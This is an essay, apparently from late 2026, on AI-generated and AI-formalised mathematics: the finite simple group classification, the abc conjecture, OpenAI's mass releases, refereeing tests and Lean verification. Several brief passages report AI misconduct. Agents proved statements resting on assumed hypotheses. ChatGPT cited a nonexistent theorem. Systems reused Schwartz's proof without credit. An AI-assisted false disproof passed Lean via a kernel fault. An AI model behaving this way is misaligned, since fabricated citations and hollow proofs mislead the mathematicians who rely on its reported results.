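Few young mathematicians entered the subject after 1983, since its main problem was supposedly solved. The people who knew which papers contained errors, and how to get around them, were growing old. Gorenstein had begun rewriting the proof with Richard Lyons and Solomon, but died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. This second-generation proof puts the argument in one place with one set of definitions. *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* gives the expected length of the new proof as about 7,000 pages.

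*Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas 2015) reported that the rewritten proof of the classification of finite simple groups was only partly complete. By 2023 it filled ten published volumes and was still unfinished. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon had also written a 350-page overview to guide readers through the original papers. A 2015 Scientific American article described the four as racing to secure the proof before they died.

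A formal proof would not depend on anyone's memory, but producing one seemed infeasible. Formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem alone had taken 15 people six years. In a Lean forum discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one participant thought it hopeless for people to formalise the whole classification of finite simple groups. They thought AI might soon manage it, because the arguments are long but need little advanced machinery.

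By August 2026 a team based at Tsinghua had formalised four of the theorems near the start of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, including Feit and Thompson's. The team's system, described in *FormaTheoria* (2026), works directly from the original papers, and in seven months it produced about 994,000 lines of Lean code from 15 books and papers. 韩 reported on 3 September that Yuan Zhou, a member of the team, still considered formalising the full classification a very long way off. Axiom Math announced a formalisation of the full classification on 26 October.

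### Twenty-four days in October

Axiom Math's staff first drew up a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. On 2 October the first AI agents started taking tasks from a shared list, according to 机器之心. Some agents split theorems into smaller ones, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed the code. Mathematicians on the staff dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers coordinated the agents. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 people.

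The agents soon produced correct proofs of the wrong statements. 机器之心 compares this to someone who has to show that a bridge can carry a heavy lorry, assumes the piers are strong enough, and then proves that the lorry gets across. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption. The staff had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

On 10 October the agents finished proving that the Monster is simple. Three days later, dozens of agents completed only one milestone task in a full day, because the remaining problems were too large for them to judge their own progress. The staff split these problems into smaller ones and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine to prove the theorem they needed.

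The finished proof has 43.1 million lines, more than eighty times as many as Flyspeck. About 1.2 million of them came from Qiuzhen-CFSG, an existing project that shares its name with the Tsinghua college where several FormaTheoria team members work. The final theorem states that every finite simple group is the same, apart from the names of its elements, as one of the groups the project has constructed. The code has no placeholders for missing proofs and relies only on Lean's standard axioms. The project lists its review status as the team's own assessment, so outside mathematicians can still check whether the definitions are correct.

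### How bad were the errors?

Most of the errors found were minor, such as typing mistakes, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions. Axiom Math counted 34 departures from the published papers that were more notable and that the project had to resolve. None of them changed the list of simple groups.

One error was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups. A lemma there says that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a group for which one of them is 1 when the lemma requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality fixed the lemma. However, a later argument had used the equation, so the staff had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the cases the weaker lemma left open.

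The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 paper on the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains the theorem for outsiders. It determines which simple groups are unbalanced, meaning that the centraliser of some involution contains an obstruction, a normal subgroup whose number of elements is odd and greater than one. (A normal subgroup is one of the pieces into which a larger group can split, like the four rotations that fix the cube's axes.) For example, the rearrangements of seven cards that need an even number of swaps form an unbalanced group. The involution that swaps cards 1 and 2 and also cards 3 and 4 has a centraliser with 24 members. Three of these leave the first four cards alone and cycle cards 5, 6 and 7, and they form an obstruction.

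Walter assumed that a certain operation, applied to a group in one family, always produces another group in that family. The agents found that it can produce a group outside the family. One counterexample starts from a group of 2 × 2 matrices over the number system with 49 elements. Raising every entry to the seventh power is an involution, meaning that doing it twice restores the original matrix. The matrices it leaves unchanged have entries in the smaller system with seven elements, and they form a group outside Walter's family.

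The theorem itself is true. Axiom Math consulted Lyons and Solomon and found a way round the error using ideas that Solomon published in 1976. The agents then proved a new result about how simple pieces of subgroups relate to one another, which appears in a 35-page paper. After the project ended, the company's mathematicians found a shorter route that did not need the new result. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* notes that other published proofs of the theorem remain valid, so the error never threatened the classification.

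In 2005 Aschbacher argued that a proof of this length was certain to contain errors, but that the chance of any one of them being hard to correct was close to zero. The formalisation largely supports this. Even the worst error took less than a month to work around, with help from AI and from two of the people who knew the proof best. But Aschbacher's prediction covered only errors in existing papers, and the lack of a paper on the quasithin case did far more damage to the proof.

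### The abc conjecture

Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture is about a thirtieth as long as the classification of finite simple groups, but specialists have disagreed about it for far longer than it would take to read. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product, 210, is much larger than 21. For 3 + 125 = 128, they are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30.

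David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed in 1985 that cases like the second are rare. They conjectured that, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many triples have a *c* larger than the product raised to that power. For example, 30 raised to the power 1.4 is about 117, so 3 + 125 = 128 is one of the exceptions for that power.

The abc conjecture would have many consequences. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where *n* is at least 4 and x, y and z are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the distinct primes that divide x, y or z is at most xyz, which is less than z³, so zⁿ is larger than that product raised to the power 4/3. The conjecture therefore allows only finitely many solutions across all such *n*. Andrew Wiles worked for years to prove that there are none.

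In August 2012, Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling about 500 pages. They rely on hundreds of pages of his earlier work and introduce what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Specialists held workshops on it in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016, but many participants left without understanding how the main argument worked.

In March 2018 Scholze and Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it fails at Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, the inequality from which the abc conjecture is supposed to follow. The theory sets up many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares measurements made in different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that one can identify the copies with one another, and that the inequality then becomes too weak to prove anything. Mochizuki replied that his proof depends on keeping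 the copies apart and that they had simplified his theory into a different one.

The proof appeared in a journal in 2021, after more than seven years of review. Mochizuki's institute publishes the journal and he was its chief editor, although he took no part in the decision. Scholze repeated the objection in a review that year, and most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle continued to treat the conjecture as open. Kirti Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, has since tried to repair the argument with a theory of his own, which neither Scholze nor Mochizuki accepts.

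In 2025 Mochizuki welcomed the idea of formalising his theory in Lean. A successful formal proof would probably end the argument, because Scholze and Stix object that one step doesn't follow, and Lean checks whether each step follows. A failed attempt would settle much less. If the people writing the code got stuck at Corollary 3.12, Mochizuki could answer that they had misunderstood the definitions, as he said of Scholze and Stix in 2018.

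No formal proof had ended the dispute by 7 December 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a new proof of the conjecture. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), Alpöge and a colleague had worked "heavily heavily" with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and had also proved a long list of other famous statements in number theory. Some mathematicians called the announcement historic, which suggests they did not think Mochizuki's proof was sound. Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026) reports that the release contains 41 files of statements written in Lean, with placeholders where the formal proofs would go. Anyone can check whether those statements match the famous conjectures, but Lean cannot yet check the proofs.

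### Why one proof was repaired and the other was not

The classification, which specialists accepted, is about thirty times longer than Mochizuki's proof, so length cannot explain the difference. The classification used methods shared by a whole field. Group theorists constantly used one another's theorems, so a wrong theorem had a good chance of contradicting another result. They also agreed on what would count as an error. When an agent finds a group for which a quantity is 1 instead of the 2 given in Aschbacher's lemma, the lemma is false as stated, and nobody needs to ask what Aschbacher meant. Mochizuki and his critics agree on which step is in dispute, but not on what objects it is about.

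The number of competent readers also matters, but less than one might expect. By 2026 few people still understood the proof of the classification, and the FormaTheoria team and Axiom Math both turned to Lyons and Solomon for help. Those two were enough, because they could explain where an argument was heading and other people could then check the details. Mochizuki's theory also has a few readers who say they understand it, many of them linked to Kyoto, but their explanations have not convinced other number theorists.

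Both cases fit Jaffe and Quinn's warning that mathematicians avoid areas where someone has already claimed a major result. Gorenstein's announcement probably delayed the quasithin proof, because mathematicians would get little credit for finishing a theorem that was supposedly finished already. The work eventually became worthwhile because so many other results needed the classification. Aschbacher, who had helped build the proof, also had his own reasons to see it completed.

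The incentives to check Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture are worse. A reader would have to spend a year or more learning a theory with few uses elsewhere. If the proof were right, Mochizuki would get the credit, and if it were wrong, the reader would end up in the same dispute as Scholze and Stix. In 2023 the Japanese businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a paper showing a fundamental flaw in the theory, but this did not end the dispute, because the two sides cannot agree on what a flaw would look like.

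If Alpöge's proof holds up, number theorists will be able to use the abc conjecture without deciding whether Mochizuki proved it, and they will have even less reason to read his 500 pages.

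## How large is the AI surge in mathematics against past growth?

Alpöge's abc announcement came at the end of a year in which AI companies had released hundreds of new theorems. How far 2026 departs from the past depends on what one counts. Papers are easy to count, but a paper may contain nothing of interest. Solved problems can be counted only if somebody wrote them down beforehand. Mathematicians care most about important results but have no agreed way to count them.

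### Papers

In 1966 the historian Kenneth May counted the titles that mathematical reviewing journals had listed since 1868. He found that the literature had grown by about 2.5% a year, doubling every 28 years. It has probably grown faster since then. Mathematical Reviews printed about 2,000 reviews in 1940, its first year, and its database now gains more than 100,000 items a year. That is 4% to 5% growth a year, though some of it comes from covering more journals.

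In August 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which looked for recent changes of pace. In combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, authors posted 377 preprints on the main preprint server in January 2026 and 743 in July. The monthly average in 2025 was 368, so January's count was about what May's growth rate of 2.5% a year would give. At that rate, the field would have reached July's level in about 2054, and at 4.5% a year in about 2041.

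METR warned that such counts do not measure discoveries, and that the increase varies a lot between fields. May had already sorted the old literature on determinants, a topic in algebra, and judged that only about one paper in seven contained new ideas or results. Nobody has sorted the extra 366 combinatorics papers in the same way.

Paper counts can also hide a surge. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, fewer than the Mathematical Reviews database adds in three days.

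### How long problems used to stay open

In 2012, Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette studied how long well-known conjectures had waited for a proof. They could not reject the simplest model, in which an open conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved each year, whatever its age. Under this model, the average wait is 100 years, and half of all conjectures are proved within 69. They thought the data were too limited for firm conclusions, partly because the number of mathematicians had grown so much over the period. The research group AI Impacts made a similar estimate from conjectures that were famous in the 2010s and got a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of proof each year.

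These waits run from the question to the proof, so they are much longer than the lags in earlier sections, which start when somebody claims an answer. They also come from famous conjectures, and a conjecture proved within a year rarely becomes famous.

Longer lists of less famous problems give similar rates. Bloom's website listed over 1,100 Erdős problems in late 2025, about 40% of them solved, according to *Formalization of Erdős problems*. If a typical problem on the site is fifty years old, mathematicians have also solved about 1% a year. The number theorist Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 open problems since 2018, and mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, or just under 2% a year.

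### The famous lists in 2026

By mid-August, AI had contributed to three solutions on the lists that METR checked. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, then another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. The conjecture was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem on Green's list, and an OpenAI model settled half of another by constructing a non-sofic group, which is a group that cannot be approximated by shuffles of finite sets.

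METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, and a rough calculation supports that. The mathematicians Ma, Tang and Xu had also solved one of Green's problems since his last revision, so the list had three new solutions in seven and a half months, if the half-solution counts as a full one. At the old rate of 13 solutions in seven years, the chance of three or more in that time is about one in nine.

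The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Both are among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. When METR counted in August, only the Poincaré conjecture had been solved, by Grigori Perelman in 2002 and 2003, so the total is now three.

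Both new theorems also answer questions on Smale's list. Mathematicians solved four of Smale's problems in the 27 years before 2026, and three more were solved in 2026, all with AI. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in one year would be about one in 2,000. Adding the lists together would count the same theorems more than once. The Riemann hypothesis is also part of David Hilbert's eighth problem, so the two theorems account for five entries across the lists.

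Companies choose problems partly for their fame, so progress on these lists may overstate progress elsewhere. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, had 17 solutions by August, 13 of them from 2010 or earlier. METR credited none of the 17 to AI. Outside mathematics, METR found a sharper acceleration in the discovery of software flaws and no clear acceleration in algorithmic optimisation.

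### Erdős problems

The Erdős list is long enough to show a trend, but its dates are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the paper that Bloom's site cites for it, although Bloom had warned against using the citations that way. The resulting series rises in 2024 and again in 2026, when the number of solutions credited to AI rose sharply. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 rise, so it is hard to say how much of the 2026 rise would have happened without AI.

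The queue of AI contributions awaiting assessment on the site had grown from one or two to nearly twenty by spring 2026. A tenfold increase could mean that ten times as many solutions were arriving and each was checked as quickly as before, or that the same number were arriving and each waited ten times as long. Most likely both the number of solutions and the wait had risen. The queue is therefore a better measure of the strain on the checkers than of the speed of discovery.

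Some Erdős problems were open mainly because few people had tried them, so a problem's age doesn't always reflect its difficulty. Quanta Magazine describes Problem 1102, a question Erdős posed in 1981 about whole numbers with no repeated prime factor. It got its first comment on the Erdős Problems site in October 2025, from Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics alongside a day job. Within weeks he had made progress on it without AI.

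### Ten results in August

At the start of August OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that each one "resolves or makes substantial progress on" a long-standing open problem. The model generated the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. One of the results was the non-sofic group, another resolved two Erdős problems, and a third resolved one more.

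Ehrhart's volume conjecture is the easiest to picture. If a convex shape on squared paper has its balance point at a grid corner and no other grid corner inside it, its area is at most 4.5 squares. The triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has exactly this area. The model found the largest possible volume in every dimension.

OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at its public model's prices, or about $200 a problem. The software developer Willison (2026), writing about the announcement on 1 August, understood the figure as $2,000 a problem. Either sum is small next to a mathematician's salary, but it leaves out the failures, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent the same money on without success.

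The same results can also be counted twice. On 8 September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported new results from OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra. They were in the same fields as the ten August results, from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, and were almost certainly the same results.

### 722 manuscripts in October

In the October release, 722 manuscripts report progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke down the results in *On mass-produced math*. By OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

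At the historical rate of about 1% a year, mathematicians would solve about 40 of 4,000 open problems annually, so the release contains about six years' worth of solutions. The comparison is loose because the historical rate comes mostly from famous conjectures, while OpenAI's 4,000 problems are a mixture. The six-year estimate also assumes that the unchecked solutions are correct.

The success rate varies widely with the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. In Epoch AI's test on 68 open problems, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%.

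The announcement also groups at least several weeks of output into a single day, since one manuscript is dated 18 September and another 30 September. OpenAI produced this output with the model it had used for Navier–Stokes, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

On average, a result took about three hours of the computing behind ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Famous problems can cost far more. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes alone, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

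The most striking paper in the release, on the zeta function, took much more than three hours. The zeros of this function control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis puts every nontrivial zero on the line where the real part is 1/2. Before October, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in any full strip to the side of that line. The model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

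As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). Below 10⁸⁰ there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes, and the new bound limits the error to about 10⁷⁰. The Riemann hypothesis (RH) limits it to about 10⁴⁰. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the October theorem an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". A proof of the full hypothesis followed a month later.

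Another manuscript is about equations such as y² = x³ − 2. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model's 62-page manuscript proves the same for solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would invalidate it.

*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were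 more errors to find. The 17 papers make up 2.4% of the release, but that is not an error rate, since not every change fixed a mathematical mistake and hardly anyone could have read the rest by then.

### How much of the release did a computer check?

Published figures for the share of the October release that Lean had checked include 42%, 45% and "162 of 722". They have different denominators.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, estimates that 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Another passage of the post, quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never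 claimed that the code always included the main theorem. The blogger's impression was that the company published while some of the formalisations were still unfinished.

Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% come with a complete Lean certificate. Their other percentages are shares of the 372 problems, and 42% of 372 is 156. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), on a French news site, gives the figure as 162 of 722 manuscripts, which would be only 22%. But 162 is 44% of 372, so the site probably compared a count of problems with the total number of papers.

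| What one counts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with some Lean code | about 325 of 722 | 45% |
| Papers whose code states the main theorem | about 252 of 722 | 35% |
| Problems with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 of 372 | 42% |

The right denominator for the share of problems safely solved is 372. Even then, the result depends on each formal statement matching its conjecture, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

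### A test with referees

Companies choose which of their successes to publish, whereas the mathematicians who run the First Proof project decided in advance what to test and published every failure. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which used ten problems that researchers had recently solved but not published. Each had a known proof of at most eight pages. The contributors promised not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except in controlled tests that kept no data. In those tests, several public models failed on all ten problems when given 30 minutes each.

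Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four AI systems on their own servers, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were programs, built by university teams, that call public models many times. The organisers hid which system had written each solution, and 30 specialists refereed the solutions, two or three to each.

Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Solutions passed if they were essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was so sure an expert could fix it that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct solution could not be rated lower than minor revisions because of missing citations.

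| System | Passes | Essentially flawless | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | 2 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | 1 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 2 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | 0 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Together the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. Server errors left ProofCouncil with no output for one problem, and timeouts corrupted parts of Momus's run. The university programs spent more but gained little. ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, passed one more problem than that model did alone, at 27 times the cost.

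Most contributors had recorded how long the problem took them or would take someone else, but these estimates did not predict which problems the AIs would solve.

| Problem | Human time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Topology of matchings | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability | several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| Operator algebras | two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
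| Random differential equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattices | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

Closeness to published work seems to have mattered more. Richard Schwartz's problem concerned a variant of the Möbius band, the loop made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and gluing its ends together. He had spent about four years, on and off, proving the original theorem. Three systems solved the variant by translating that proof, and two of them did not cite it. ProofCouncil even kept the labels from Schwartz's paper. On the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was almost exactly what it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. Referees complained more generally that the AIs wrote out routine steps in detail and hurried past the hard ones.

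But ProofCouncil's solution to the problem on random equations was new, and along the way it proved a stronger result than the human solution did.

The table of costs leaves out the time specialists spent grading. Thirty of them met for two days, about 60 working days in all, to referee 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that rate, refereeing the 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days, and one of those manuscripts is 199 pages long. The AI systems tested were those available in May, before Astra.

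### Important results

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one way to measure the importance of new results. Its open-problems benchmark is a fixed set of problems that mathematicians sort into tiers of significance, so each solution has a rank and can be counted as a share of the set. Most announced results aren't drawn from a ranked set like this, and people judge their importance afterwards.

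Leech and colleagues report that the October release contains claimed solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. They think at least three of the results each deserve a Fields Medal. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four medals every four years, usually for several results together, so three such results in one day would be several years' worth. According to TechSpot, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that the zeta function paper would win a human "an instant Fields Medal".

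Specialists disagree about importance even when they agree about a proof. Yuen (2026) recalled in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* not having heard of the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Smale's list, until somebody disproved it. But Yuen wrote of the August results, "I feel their importance in my bones". One of them settled a question about quantum games that Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

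In April 2026 Bloom published a list of the ten Erdős problems he considered most important. It included the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May, so Bloom's judgment of its importance was not made in hindsight. By August OpenAI could cite five papers by other mathematicians that followed from the disproof, including one by Bloom and three colleagues showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

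## Can machine checking keep up with machine proving?

OpenAI published more than half of its October manuscripts without any Lean code. Formalising a proof evidently still takes some effort, even for a company that can run thousands of AI agents. But it takes far less than in the 2000s, when a team could spend years on one theorem.

### The falling cost of a formal proof

Early users of proof assistants accepted that extra work because they distrusted ordinary checking. Voevodsky's reasons included two errors of his own. He went on believing one of his results for about fifteen years after a counterexample appeared. A key lemma in a paper he wrote in 1993 was also wrong. Several groups of mathematicians studied and used the paper, but the mistake came to light only around 2000, when Deligne attended Voevodsky's lectures and checked every step. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough. Voevodsky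 later wrote that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if its author is trusted and it resembles arguments known to be correct. He spent his last years working on foundations for mathematics that a computer could check.

| Result | Finished | Who formalised it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem (255 pages) | 2012 | 15 people | 6 years |
| Liquid tensor theorem | 2022 | Johan Commelin and volunteers | 19 months |
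| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (33 pages) | 2023 | Tao and volunteers | 3 weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | Anthropic's agents | 11 days |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force (166 pages) | September 2026 | OpenAI's models | 17 hours |

Gonthier's team had to write much of the underlying algebra in Coq before they could start on the odd order theorem, Feit and Thompson's 1963 result.

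Scholze had proved the liquid tensor theorem, which supports a new approach to mathematical analysis. He spent much of 2019 "obsessed" with the proof but still had "some small lingering doubts", according to *Lean* (2026), a talk by Lean's creator, de Moura. In December 2020 Scholze challenged the Lean community to check the proof. Commelin's team found that it needed only minor corrections, and they simplified it without fully understanding it.

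The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture concerns sets that grow very little when you add their members together. Tao's team formalised its proof before he and his co-authors had submitted the paper to a journal, according to a post by Kevin Buzzard quoted in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof takes five to ten times as much work as writing it, but that estimate went out of date almost at once. The number theorist Sidharth Hariharan had been working with the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska since 2023 to formalise her proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, the start-up Math, Inc. overtook them with an AI system called Gauss. The company then gave Gauss only the paper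 on the 24-dimensional case, and Gauss formalised that too.

The other milestones came quickly. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) lists 130,000 lines of topology, posted in January, that an AI wrote in two weeks, and a project at Meta that had formalised a large part of 26 textbooks by May. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed on 4 September. Dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote it, and at 13 million lines it is about five times as long as Mathlib.

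It is hard to say by what factor the effort of formalising proofs has fallen, because the early figures measure human labour and the recent ones measure elapsed time. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise OpenAI's 166 pages, or 800 hours a page. This takes 40 hours for a textbook page, roughly the benchmark Hales gave in 2008, and multiplies it by 20 because research papers are denser.

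The factor of 20 is a guess and looks too high. Flyspeck took 20 work-years, or 40,000 hours, for a 300-page proof, which is about 130 hours per page. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 22,000 hours, or eleven work-years. OpenAI needed 17 hours, though many copies of its model may have been working at once. The saving in human labour is very large on either estimate.

Some of the saving comes from earlier human work. Anyone who formalises a proof in Lean today can cite nearly 300,000 theorems from Mathlib, a library written by more than 700 people. Formalising still takes more work in areas that Mathlib covers thinly. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that many areas lacked the building blocks and that the company could not yet formalise proofs in them.

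### Who can run the check?

A formal proof usually takes little time to check. Rechecking the 470,000 lines of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took independent researchers between 212 seconds and 15 minutes, according to the blog Shape of Code.

The Fermat proof was harder to recheck. Anthropic asked Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of his computer, in case the AI had written something that would delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Anyone with enough money can avoid borrowing a computer from the company whose proof they are checking, but few mathematics departments have such machines to spare.

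### A true theorem that nobody meant

Lean can certify a theorem that differs from the one its author intended. For example, Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 = 3 + 7. Suppose a programmer writes this as "for every even *n* above 2, there are primes *p* and *q* with *n* − *p* − *q* = 0". In ordinary arithmetic the two statements are equivalent, but when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. For *n* = 10 we can therefore choose *p* = 11 and *q* = 2, because 10 − 11 = 0 and 0 − 2 = 0. There is always a prime above *n*, so the same trick works for every *n*. Lean would accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

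A mistake in the other direction is easier to notice. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If the code leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Klowden and Tao warn that an AI could then produce a certified proof that Fermat was wrong, which somebody would surely investigate. In general, a coded statement that claims too much tends to be noticed because no proof of it exists, while one that claims too little can be certified without attracting attention.

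For short statements, the remedy is to separate the statement from the proof. A person writes a small file that states the theorem using only Mathlib's definitions. A program called comparator then confirms that the large AI-written proof establishes exactly that statement from the standard axioms. A reader who trusts Mathlib needs to read only the small file. An entry on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describes such a check on the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

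This works less well when Mathlib lacks the concepts. According to Buzzard's post on Xena, a recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, scattered through 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that the code defines the sporadic groups correctly.

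He thinks the best evidence that the classification is correctly stated is that Axiom Math's agents proved it. If the code for the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This is a good argument against definitions that are too narrow, but it doesn't rule out one that is too broad. If a slip in the code let any group count as the Monster, the theorem would be trivially true, and it would take a reader or a separate test to catch the mistake, such as a proof that the coded Monster has the known number of elements.

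In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton, who with Alan Perlis had argued in 1979 that trust in theorems comes from discussion, say they think definitions are a far deeper problem. Their example is Euler's rule that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on which solids the rule covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect the same of formal definitions, so that provers will never finish checking an interesting theorem. The formal proofs of 2026 count against that prediction. Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification are interesting theorems, and specialists had agreed on the definitions behind them long before anyone coded them. The Euler example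 is a better warning about new subjects, where the definitions are still changing.

Companies that test AI systems face the same problem on a smaller scale. For its set of 68 open Erdős problems, Epoch AI took 50 coded statements from a collection that Google maintains and had an AI write the other 18. Epoch AI warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* that its staff are not Lean experts and that some statements may contain errors.

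### Faults in the kernel

In the summer of 2026 people found several faults in Lean's kernel, mostly with help from AI. A release note dated 22 July records the repair of one that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number *n* eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it with 3*n* + 1 when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

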